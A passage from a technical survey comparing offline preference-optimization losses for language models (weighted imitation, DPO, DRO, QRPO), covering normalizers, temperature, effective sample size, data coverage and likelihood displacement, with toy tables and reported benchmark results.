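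Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to biases that affect every response to a prompt. A pairwise loss pushes scores up and down by equal amounts, so it does not directly shift all the scores for a prompt together. Pointwise losses do, which uses model capacity that could go to harder pairs. The explanation predicts little difference on very easy or very hard tasks, as they observed. The explanation also conflicts with the case for NCA. Chen and colleagues found that NCA beat DPO on mathematics and programming, but in Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics tests, pairwise losses matched or outperformed pointwise ones.

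In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, imitation through SFT on UltraFeedback gave a length-controlled score of 6.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO on pairs from the same dataset then raised it to 23.4%. The original ORPO loss includes an imitation term for the preferred response. When training started from the SFT model, which had already learned from UltraFeedback, including that term lowered ORPO's score from 24.1% to 13.4%.

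DPO, IPO and SLiC also share a weakness when the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, if one of these losses improves the policy on the poor prompts, it makes the policy worse on the ideal ones. The margin is zero whenever π = π_ref, and with almost any preference data, moving the margin away from zero can lower the loss. But weighted imitation of π* has the same problem, because the RLHF target moves away from the reference on every prompt where the rewards differ.

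The newer experiments support Tajwar and colleagues' findings that contrastive losses beat preferred-only SFT and that methods tie on easier tasks. They also show that the kind of contrast matters, since pointwise losses lower the probability of bad responses too but still did worse on the larger models.

There is much less evidence against graded weights. Tajwar and colleagues tested offline RWR only on the bandit and length tasks, and Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test RWR or AWR at all. Du and colleagues mostly found that weighted imitation did better than DPO, but they did not compare the two under equal conditions. A cleaner test would train InfoNCA and weighted imitation on the same responses with the same weights, so that the losses differ only in the log-sum-exp term. Neither Tajwar and colleagues nor Gorbatovski and colleagues ran that comparison.

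## What a weighted loss optimizes on a finite dataset

The derivations of weighted imitation average over a whole distribution of responses, but a ranked dataset has only a few per prompt. We can work out exactly which model minimizes the loss on such a dataset.

Take one prompt x with recorded responses y₁, …, y_K and positive weights w₁, …, w_K. Let W(x) be the sum of the weights and p_i = w_i/W(x) the share of each response. The loss on this prompt is

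−Σᵢ w_i·log π(y_i|x) = W(x)·[KL(p‖π) + H(p)],

where H(p) = −Σᵢ p_i·log p_i is the entropy of the shares. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only when π = p. The best model therefore gives every recorded response a probability equal to its share and gives all other responses zero. If a response appears more than once, its shares add up.

### The data distribution as the anchor

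Suppose the dataset contains the toy responses A, B and C once each, but not D. At β = 1, their weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The table compares the result with the RLHF target, restricted to the same three responses.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the dataset | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reference policy, rescaled to these three | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Weighted imitation, β = 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
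| RLHF target, rescaled to these three | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

With the same rewards and temperature, weighted imitation gives C twice the probability that RLHF would, because C is as common as A in the dataset but rare under the reference policy. The reference policy affects weighted imitation only as the starting point for training.

Multiplying each weight by π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x) would restore the RLHF target. In this dataset μ is the same for all three responses, so the weight π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β) is enough. Du and colleagues at one point describe their weights in this form, but their loss uses exp(r/β)/Z(x), which is correct only if π_ref generated the responses.

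The correction is hard to use on real text because the probabilities of long responses differ so much. If two 100-token responses differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token under the reference policy, one is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. At β = 1, this difference outweighs any reward gap smaller than 10.

Developers can instead change the reference policy. If they first fine-tune the model on the dataset with equal weights and the model fits it exactly, the new reference gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. The RLHF target for that reference is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, the same as for weighted imitation. So weighted imitation solves an RLHF problem that penalizes distance from the dataset rather than from the original model. This is an advantage if a stronger model wrote the responses, but a drawback if the responses are worse than the original model's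 own.

### Prompts that count unequally

Added up over the dataset, the part of the loss that depends on the model is

Σ_x W(x)·KL(p‖π).

With many responses per prompt, W(x)/K approaches Z(x), the normalizer of the distribution that AWR imitates. The AWR derivation drops this normalizer, so each prompt counts in proportion to Z(x).

This matters only when the model has to compromise between prompts. Suppose a small model must give long answers with the same probability on two prompts, and the ideal probabilities are 90% on one and 10% on the other. If the prompts have equal total weight, the best compromise is 50%. If the first prompt has 20 times the total weight of the second, the best compromise is 86%.

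Each prompt's rewards include a free constant, so differences in W(x) between prompts can be arbitrary, and a low temperature magnifies them. Adding 3 to all of a prompt's rewards multiplies its weight by about 20 at β = 1, 400 at β = 0.5, and 10¹³ at β = 0.1. With raw reward-model scores and a low temperature, the few prompts that happen to have high scores can receive nearly all the training weight.

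When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the constant is no longer arbitrary, but prompts still count unequally. If the reference policy answers correctly with probability s, then the normalizer, also called the partition function, is Z(x) = 1 − s + s·exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, Z(x) is nine times as large for a prompt with a 90% success rate as for one with a 10% success rate, so the unnormalized loss gives more weight to easy questions. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) proposes using Z(x) to schedule training by difficulty.

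One simple repair is to use advantages instead of raw rewards. Another is to divide each weight by the average weight in the prompt's list. The table shows each prompt's average weight under each rule at β = 1.

| Rewards of the three responses | Raw rewards | Advantages | Normalized within the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 74.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0, 3, 6 | 141.5 | 7.0 | 1 |

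Advantage weighting still gives more weight to prompts whose responses differ greatly in reward, which may be desirable because the model has more to learn from them. But the spread also depends on how confident the reward model is about a topic. Normalizing within each list removes this effect too, and it requires no extra responses because every prompt in ranked data has at least two scored ones.

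Researchers in robot control usually leave out the normalizer. *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes AWR as setting it to 1, and *CounterAlign* (2026), which trains robot models that take images and instructions as input, also omits it, citing standard practice.

*AWAC* (2020), which introduced advantage-weighted actor-critic, is one of the few papers to test the omission. The table shows success rates on three simulated robotic hand tasks after offline and then online training.

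| Task | With the normalizer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pen | 84% | 98% |
| Door | 0% | 95% |
| Relocate | 0% | 54% |

The paper suggests that errors in estimating Z from ten sampled actions per state outweighed the benefit of the correction. The estimate also had a systematic problem because it averaged over actions from the current policy, while Z in the paper's derivation averages over the actions in the data. The result is therefore evidence against dividing by a poor estimate, but it provides little evidence about normalizing within a list, where the weights of all the recorded responses are known.

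### Temperature and effective sample size

The temperature controls how far the target moves from the dataset. The next table again uses A, B and C once each. It includes the KL divergence of the target from the equally weighted list and the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted responses that the weighted list is equivalent to.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the list | Effective sample size |
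|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 1.32 | 0.08 | 2.59 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 1.85 | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Near zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

A very large β gives plain SFT on all the responses, good and bad, while a β near zero gives SFT on the top response alone. Lowering β from 2 to 0.5 raises the average reward by about half a point but halves the effective sample size, so the model in effect learns from fewer examples.

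Much more data is lost if the weights are not normalized within each list, because each response's share of the total weight then depends on the rewards for other prompts. If rewards across a large dataset follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−s²/β²) of the total. Out of 10,000 responses, that leaves about 9,600 at β = 5s, 3,700 at β = s and 180 at β = s/2. Normalizing within each list keeps the effective sample size at one response per prompt or more at any temperature.

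### A limit of log K on the target

With K different responses to a prompt, the target's divergence from the equally weighted list is log K − H(p), where H(p) is the target's entropy. Entropy is never negative, so the divergence is at most log K, whatever the temperature or the errors in the rewards. This limit is 0.69 for two responses, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for sixteen, and the target reaches it when one response has all the weight. DPO has no comparable limit when raters are unanimous.

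A small divergence also limits how much the average reward can rise. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for robot control. For episodes with only one action and rewards between 0 and R, it implies that the average reward can rise by at most 2R·√(KL/2). For A, B and C at β = 1, the bound is 1.46 and the actual rise is 0.58. The bound is loose, but it explains why a policy that stays close to poor data cannot be good, whatever the value of β.

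The limit applies to distance from the list, so the trained model can still end up very far from π_ref. If the dataset contains each of the four toy responses once, the target at β = 1 has a divergence of 0.79 from the list but 3.56 from the reference policy, because D makes up a quarter of the list but only 1% of the reference policy's responses. Real responses are far less likely than D under the reference policy. If it gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, a model that always produces that response has a divergence of 69 from the reference policy.

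In practice, training stops long before the model memorizes whole responses. A new prompt has no list of responses, so the model's behaviour on it depends on how the network generalizes, which the log K limit does not constrain.

### One response per prompt

If each prompt has only one response (K = 1), that response has a share of 1 whatever its weight, which is Kozakowski and colleagues' result for AWR. If the model can also fit every prompt separately, the weights affect how quickly it learns each response but not the policy it converges to.

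The problem is more general because language models generate text one token at a time. Suppose a prompt has two recorded responses, one beginning with "Yes" and the other with "No". For a perfectly flexible model, the weights determine only the probability of that first word. Each first word has a single recorded continuation, so every later token has an optimal probability of one, whatever the weight of the response. The same happens when Mukherjee and colleagues weight every turn of a conversation by the reward of the whole conversation. Once two recorded conversations have diverged, each later turn has a history that occurs only once, so its weight no longer affects the optimum.

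Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested the effect of loss weights in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. On average, networks trained with different loss weights gave the same label to 82% of test images, slightly more than the 78% for networks with the same loss weights but different random starting points.

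Byrd and Lipton attribute the fading effect of the weights to separability. The weights determine how errors on one class trade off against errors on the other, and a network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to make that trade-off. Even when they gave 5% of the images the wrong label, the weights had little effect, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) analyses linear models on separable data and concludes that the weights act by changing the speed of convergence. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on several architectures and again found that the weights had a strong effect early in training that later faded.

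This result does not apply to ranked data if training keeps several responses to each prompt. A model cannot give two different responses to the same prompt a probability of one, so the data are not separable and the weights continue to affect how the model divides probability among those responses. But the effect of weighting one prompt more than another still fades with enough training, as does the effect of all weights if the dataset keeps only the winner of each comparison.

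The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize sentences with the same meaning. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Alignment training also usually lasts a few epochs, so weights can matter a great deal even with one response per prompt. Their effect depends on when training stops, and no derivation of RWR or AWR accounts for this.

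L2 regularization, which penalizes large network parameters, restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A KL penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point would probably help as L2 regularization does, by stopping the model from fitting every example perfectly. Removing examples from one class also had a clear effect on the predictions. For single responses, discarding the bad ones should therefore be more reliable than giving them small weights.

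### Evidence from robot control

The largest test of advantage weighting comes from robot control. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, asked what limits methods that learn from fixed data. These methods first fit a value function, which predicts how good an action is, and then use it to train a policy. Park and colleagues varied the amount of data for each step separately and compared three ways of getting from the value function to a policy:

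- AWR imitates the recorded actions with exponential advantage weights.
- DDPG+BC changes the policy's action in whatever direction increases its predicted value, and adds an imitation term that keeps it near the data.
- SfBC samples many actions from a policy that imitates the data, and picks the one with the highest predicted value.

They did 15,488 training runs on eight simulated environments, with eight random seeds per setting, and tuned each method separately for every amount of data. In each environment they fitted the value function with implicit Q-learning (IQL) and, separately, with a second method. The second method was contrastive RL on the two tasks where the robot has to reach a given goal, and SARSA, a simpler method, on the rest. The table gives scores averaged over all amounts of data.

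| Environment | AWR, IQL values | DDPG+BC, IQL values | AWR, other values | DDPG+BC, other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze with goals | 51 | 58 | 37 | 58 |
| AntMaze | 12 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 86 | 79 | 83 |
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 94 | 193 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 78 | 131 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 56 | 61 |
| Walker2d | 73 | 81 | 79 | 84 |
| Roboverse with goals | 23 | 20 | 13 | 16 |

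Park and colleagues count DDPG+BC as at least as good as AWR in 15 of the 16 settings, treating 52 against 53 on Hopper as a tie. DDPG+BC had the higher average in 13 settings, and its lead was largest on the exploratory datasets, which contain varied and mostly poor actions. AWR still did badly on the walker task at β = 0.01, so lowering the temperature did not fix the problem. SfBC also beat AWR in nine settings and lost to it in six.

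More data for the value function often helped DDPG+BC considerably. AWR's performance depended more on the amount of data for the policy, which suggests that it fails to use much of the information in the learned value function. Park and colleagues advise never using value-weighted imitation, whatever the value function.

They also found a limit that affects all three methods. On six tasks, they let trained policies keep learning by interacting with the environment. The policies often improved only in the situations they encountered, while their accuracy on the original data stayed flat. Datasets that covered more situations could therefore beat datasets with better actions. A milder version of this problem occurs in language models when a long answer or a conversation leads to unfamiliar text.

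### Which explanations carry over to text

Park and colleagues offer three reasons for AWR's weakness. One is that the actions it learns, which are vectors of numbers in robot tasks, stay within the range spanned by the recorded actions. DDPG+BC can follow the slope of the value function beyond that range. On the walker task, its actions were much more spread out than AWR's, which clustered near zero.

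This argument does not apply directly to text, because sentences can't be averaged or moved a small step towards a better one. The broader point still applies, since a reward model can score responses outside the dataset and weighted imitation doesn't use it that way, but DPO doesn't either. For language models, the closest counterpart of DDPG+BC is RLHF, which does score new responses, and the counterpart of SfBC is sampling several answers and keeping the best. The control results are therefore better evidence for using the reward model on new responses than for using DPO on the existing dataset.

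Mao and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods that only use recorded actions, and add that suppressing the influence of bad actions is difficult with these methods. Their method searches for better actions in a small neighbourhood of each recorded one, with a larger radius around poor actions. It then trains the policy by weighted regression towards the improved actions. Mao and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks, so weighted regression evidently works well if it has good actions to imitate. For text, the equivalent would be to rewrite the recorded responses before imitating them, but that would create new data.

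The argument about effective sample size carries over fully, since it depends only on the weights. Park and colleagues note that one action with a weight of e¹⁰ can outweigh many with weights of e². On their smallest dataset for the maze with goals, AWR at β = 1/3 overfitted severely, with training loss falling while held-out loss rose. DDPG+BC doesn't weight examples and avoids this problem.

Their remaining explanation is that AWR's weights are always positive, so the loss can raise the likelihood of every recorded action, however bad. If each situation occurs only once and the network is flexible enough, AWR can memorize all the actions and reduce to unweighted imitation. For text, this applies fully to datasets with one response per prompt. When a prompt has several responses, they must share its probability, so the weights still matter, as the exact minimizer shows. A network that has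 not reached that minimizer may still make all the recorded responses more likely for a while by taking probability from the many responses not in the data.

Negative weights would avoid the memorization, but *CounterAlign* argues against using them on fixed data because they are tolerable only when a policy keeps collecting new samples and can recover from a bad update.

### DRO: learning the normalizer

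Two methods for language models avoid choosing between positive and negative weights. They calculate each response's probability under the RLHF target and train the model to match it. The calculation requires the normalizer Z(x), which cancels out in DPO.

Direct reward optimization (DRO), by Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, learns the normalizer. A second network V(x) estimates β·log Z(x), and both networks minimize the average of

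½·[r(x,y) − V(x) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²

over the dataset. In the toy example at β = 1, the correct V is 0.97. A has a reward of 0, so the loss pushes its probability down from 60%, and stops when the log-ratio reaches −0.97, at 23%. The loss can thus lower the probability of bad responses without the danger that worries Du and colleagues, because a squared error has a minimum at a finite probability.

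Richemond and colleagues prove that the pair π* and β·log Z is the only optimum if the data distribution can produce exactly the responses that π_ref can. Under that condition, the proportions in the dataset don't matter, so DRO is anchored to π_ref, unlike weighted imitation. V(x) reduces noise as a baseline would, but removing it or replacing it with a different function would also bias the gradient, because the responses don't come from the current policy.

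The condition on the data is strict. If the dataset contains only A, B and C, the loss can reach zero for any V of at least 0.73. The probabilities of the three responses keep the correct ratios of 0.29 to 0.39 to 0.32, but the loss doesn't determine their total. With one response per prompt, a flexible value network could make the loss zero by setting V(x) equal to the reward, leaving the policy unchanged. DRO is designed for single responses with a rating, such as a thumbs-up, so it relies on V to generalize from one prompt to another.

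The experiments trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and used PaLM 2 as the judge. They mainly compared DRO with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also learns from single ratings. But according to Richemond and colleagues, KTO assumes the same normalizer for every prompt in a batch. DRO won 63.4% of comparisons with KTO on the smaller model and 57.5% on the larger one. Against the SFT model that training started from, the larger DRO model won 81.5% of comparisons and KTO won 78.2%.

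In a shorter run on the smaller model, using a single value for the whole batch lowered DRO's win rate against SFT from 76.6% to 72.1%, which suggests that a more detailed estimate of the normalizer helps. Having the policy and V share one network lowered the win rate more, to between 55% and 58%. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few tasks and small models, and they did not compare DRO with DPO or with weighted imitation.

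*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) keeps the squared loss but replaces the value network with a direct estimate of Z(x) from the recorded rewards.

### QRPO: a reward with a known normalizer

Estimating Z(x) directly is difficult at low temperatures. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, observe that Z(x) depends only on the distribution of rewards among the reference policy's responses, because Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over those responses. Rare responses with very high rewards dominate that average. Matrenok et al. calculate that a usable estimate at β = 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁰ samples if the rewards follow a standard normal distribution.

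Their method, QRPO, changes the reward so that no estimate of Z is necessary. The new reward q(x,y) is the fraction of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than y. If the original rewards are continuous, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and the normalizer is

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β·(exp(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1 this is about 2,200 for every prompt. QRPO then minimizes the same kind of squared error as DRO, with this known value in place of V(x). Every response has a definite target probability, even if it is the only one for its prompt. At β = 0.1, the target makes a top response ten times as likely as under the reference policy and a median response about one-fifteenth as likely. Responses below roughly the 77th percentile lose probability.

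Quantile rewards would also help weighted imitation. If π_ref generated the data, they would give every prompt the same normalizer, so omitting it would do no harm.

Replacing rewards with quantiles changes the target policy. A quantile measures how rare it is to do as well as a given response, but not how much better that response is than another. In the toy example, C's quantile is 0.99 and D's is 1, although their rewards are 2 and 4. At β = 0.1, the target gives C a probability of 38% and D only 5%. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the new target as an approximation to sampling 1/β + 1 responses and keeping the best.

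QRPO also needs new responses from the reference policy, which generates 1 to 20 per prompt before training. A reward model scores them to estimate the quantiles. One to three per prompt were enough when the training responses came from a stronger model, because almost all of the training responses then ranked near the top.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method. The baselines included SimPO and REBEL, which fits differences in log-ratios to differences in rewards. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 for the best model of each method.

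| Model and dataset | Before training | SFT on preferred responses | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 23.0 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 9.8 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 25.3 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 13.4 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

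QRPO came first or tied for first everywhere, though its lead over SimPO on Mistral was negligible. Imitation of the preferred responses did far worse than any other method, and on UltraFeedback it made both models worse. Matrenok and colleagues consider that dataset lower in quality than the models' own answers, so we would expect this result from a loss anchored to the data. The other methods had an advantage on UltraFeedback because most of their best models there learned from responses that the starting model had generated rather than from the original dataset.

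Matrenok and colleagues also trained the Llama model to solve programming problems from LeetCode, using the share of tests passed as the reward. QRPO raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, and DPO raised it to 30.2%. SFT on correct solutions lowered it to 18.8%. As in the chat experiments, they did not test imitation with exponential weights, as in RWR and AWR, so the results are evidence only against equal-weight imitation of good responses.

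## Responses missing from the data

Weighted imitation and DPO both train only on recorded responses. Some researchers therefore argue that coverage, meaning how fully the dataset contains the responses a good policy would give, matters more than the choice of loss. Pan and colleagues' finding that DPO depends largely on the quality of the preferred answers gives some support to this view. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, argue that training without a reward model and fresh samples has a disadvantage that depends on coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, add that the information in the original dataset limits every method that learns from it.

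### A good response that nobody sampled

In the toy example, the reference policy gives D a probability of 1%, so four draws all miss it with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. But the target distribution at β = 1 gives D a probability of 21%. A 95% chance of seeing D at least once would require about 300 draws.

Suppose the four draws are A, A, B and C. At β = 1, the best fit for weighted imitation assigns 17% to A, 22% to B, 61% to C and 0% to D. The reward model would score D at 4, but only RLHF would eventually produce D and score it, because it keeps generating responses.

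With fixed data, D can gain probability only if the network generalizes from other responses. There is some evidence that networks do this. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO step also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, but hardly affected unrelated ones.

How much this helps depends on which responses the network treats as similar. Suppose training can change only one number, w, and the policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(w·φ(y)), where φ is some feature of the response. The table shows D's probability after training on data that omits D. Weighted imitation uses the four draws, and DPO uses many raters' comparisons of A, B and C.

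| What the model shares between responses | Weighted imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a separate logit for each response) | 0% | 1.3% |
| A feature that tracks quality (0, 1, 2 and 4) | 16% | 21% |
| A feature on which D looks like A (0, 1, 2 and 0) | 0.2% | 0.5% |

If the feature tracks quality, the trend from A to C extends to D, the response missing from the data, and DPO reaches the exact target. If D resembles A, both methods make D less likely. If nothing learned from the listed responses carries over to D, DPO raises D's probability slightly, but only because A lost probability, so an unlisted bad response would gain by the same factor.

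Song and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. In one, they described 100 responses using 16 shared features and collected 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. The best response was not among those 50. DPO and online reinforcement learning both made it more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average. In another simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although nothing in the data indicated whether they were good.

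### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss fixes only the ratios among listed responses, so training can move probability to unlisted ones. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that training on fixed data can therefore produce bad policies that choose responses outside the data and still have a low loss.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call likelihood displacement, a common symptom in which the loss falls but the preferred responses become less likely. This is harmless if the probability shifts to equally good responses, such as paraphrases. They call the displacement catastrophic if the probability shifts to much worse responses.

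Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and each answer was one token long. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of answers. The table shows the preferred answer's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
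|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

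Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes" because of how language models compute probabilities. A model represents the text so far as a hidden vector, and each token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's output vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's.

Suppose output vectors have one coordinate, for agreement, with values of 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". Adding η times this difference to the hidden state changes the logits by +0.5η for "Yes", −0.5η for "No" and −0.75η for "Never". This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which lowers the loss, but only the logit for "Yes" rises. Real training also changes the output vectors, which can offset some of this effect.

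For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES, equal to h_w·h_l − ‖h_w‖². Here h_w is the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred response, and h_l is the same sum for the rejected one. The first term reflects the effect in Tajwar and colleagues' lemma, where lowering the probability of a similar response also lowers that of the preferred one. The second reflects the direct upward push on the preferred response. A high score therefore predicts that the preferred response will become less likely.

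To test this, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Training lowered the probability of the preferred responses more in groups with higher scores, and raised it in groups with low scores. The edit distance between the preferred and dispreferred responses did not predict the drops.

Displacement was most harmful in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse unsafe prompts. They had each model write two answers to each prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a second reward model chose between them. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

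Adding an SFT term for the preferred answers prevented the drop, which supports the case for imitation. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well.

Later work has tried to control where the lost probability goes. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a theorem on how this probability can shift to unlisted responses, particularly ones that were already likely. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the problem to a simplified regularizer in DPO. The full regularizer covers all possible responses and fixes a baseline for the unlisted ones, but computing it exactly is infeasible, so the paper's method approximates it. The problem remains open, and two 2026 papers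 propose further remedies, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*.

### How much coverage each method needs

Theorists measure coverage by how much more likely a response is under some policy than under the distribution that produced the data, here π_ref. Single-policy coverage limits π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so it only requires the data to include responses that the target policy π* favours. In the toy example, D has the largest ratio, about 21.

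All-policy coverage, also called global coverage, limits the ratio for every possible policy, including one that always gives the rarest response. The limit is therefore one divided by the smallest reference probability, which is 100 in the toy example but about 10³⁰ for a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability one half.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses with probability 50% each and never produces a third, gibberish response. The first two have rewards of 1 and 0. The table compares the RLHF target at β = 1 with a policy that multiplies the target's probabilities for those two responses by e^(−0.1).

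| | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| RLHF target | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Leaky policy | 66% | 24% | 10% |

The leaky policy keeps the ratio between the listed responses, so its DPO loss is as low as the target's. As a reward model, it is wrong by only 0.1 on each listed response. But the reference policy never produces the gibberish, so the leaky policy's KL divergence from it is infinite and its RLHF objective is minus infinity. If the reference gave the gibberish a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the gibberish had a reward of 0, the leaky policy's objective would be about −5.7, compared with 0.62 for the target. At β = 0.1, a policy with the same error of 0.1 would put 63% of its probability on gibberish.

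The proof shows that DPO's loss allows such a policy, but not that training will produce one. Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest that the problem does occur in practice, though in a less extreme form. Weighted imitation does not have this flaw at its exact optimum. Moving 10% of the probability to gibberish lowers the log-probability of every listed response by about 0.1, so the weighted loss rises.

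RLHF also avoids the leak, because it applies the KL penalty to the policy's own responses. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF solution makes no response more than exp(2R/β) times as likely as under the reference. With R = 1 and β = 1, this factor is about 7, which keeps the gibberish negligible. Song and colleagues prove that the RLHF solution falls short of the best objective value by at most order C·√ε, where ε is the reward model's average squared error on the data. C only has to hold for policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference. DPO has a similar guarantee, but its C has to hold for all policies.

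RLHF's advantage can be smaller than this suggests, because C can grow exponentially even for policies within a limited KL divergence. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF. Chi-squared preference optimization, a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty, has a guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage.

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabeled samples. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence between the model and the reference from 69 to 49. On general chat, it scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 against DPO's 28.4%, although HyPO also had a length penalty there and took 18 hours to train instead of 3. The fresh samples help keep probability from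 shifting to bad responses, but the model can't learn from them that D is good, because nobody scores them.

### Does coverage explain the advantage of fresh samples?

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested coverage directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabelled four datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model that stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller models with the IPO loss, either offline on the labelled pairs or online on fresh responses. A second preference model, fitted to the same pairs, judged the fresh responses, so the online method got no more information from the first preference model than the offline method did.

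At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally won more comparisons, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarization and helpfulness.

Online training also uses more varied responses, which might explain its lead. To check, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them offline, so that the offline method had exactly the same coverage. With IPO, a contrastive loss, this did little to close the gap, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons, where most of the gap closed. Coverage alone therefore does not explain the gap for IPO. The order of the data also matters, since each batch in an online run comes from roughly the current policy.

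Tang and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the test with a loss that imitates the better response of each pair. Online training again beat ordinary offline training on two of three datasets, but offline training on the shuffled online data roughly matched the online results. For imitation, then, which responses are in the dataset seems to matter much more than when the model sees them. However, collecting that dataset requires running the online method first.

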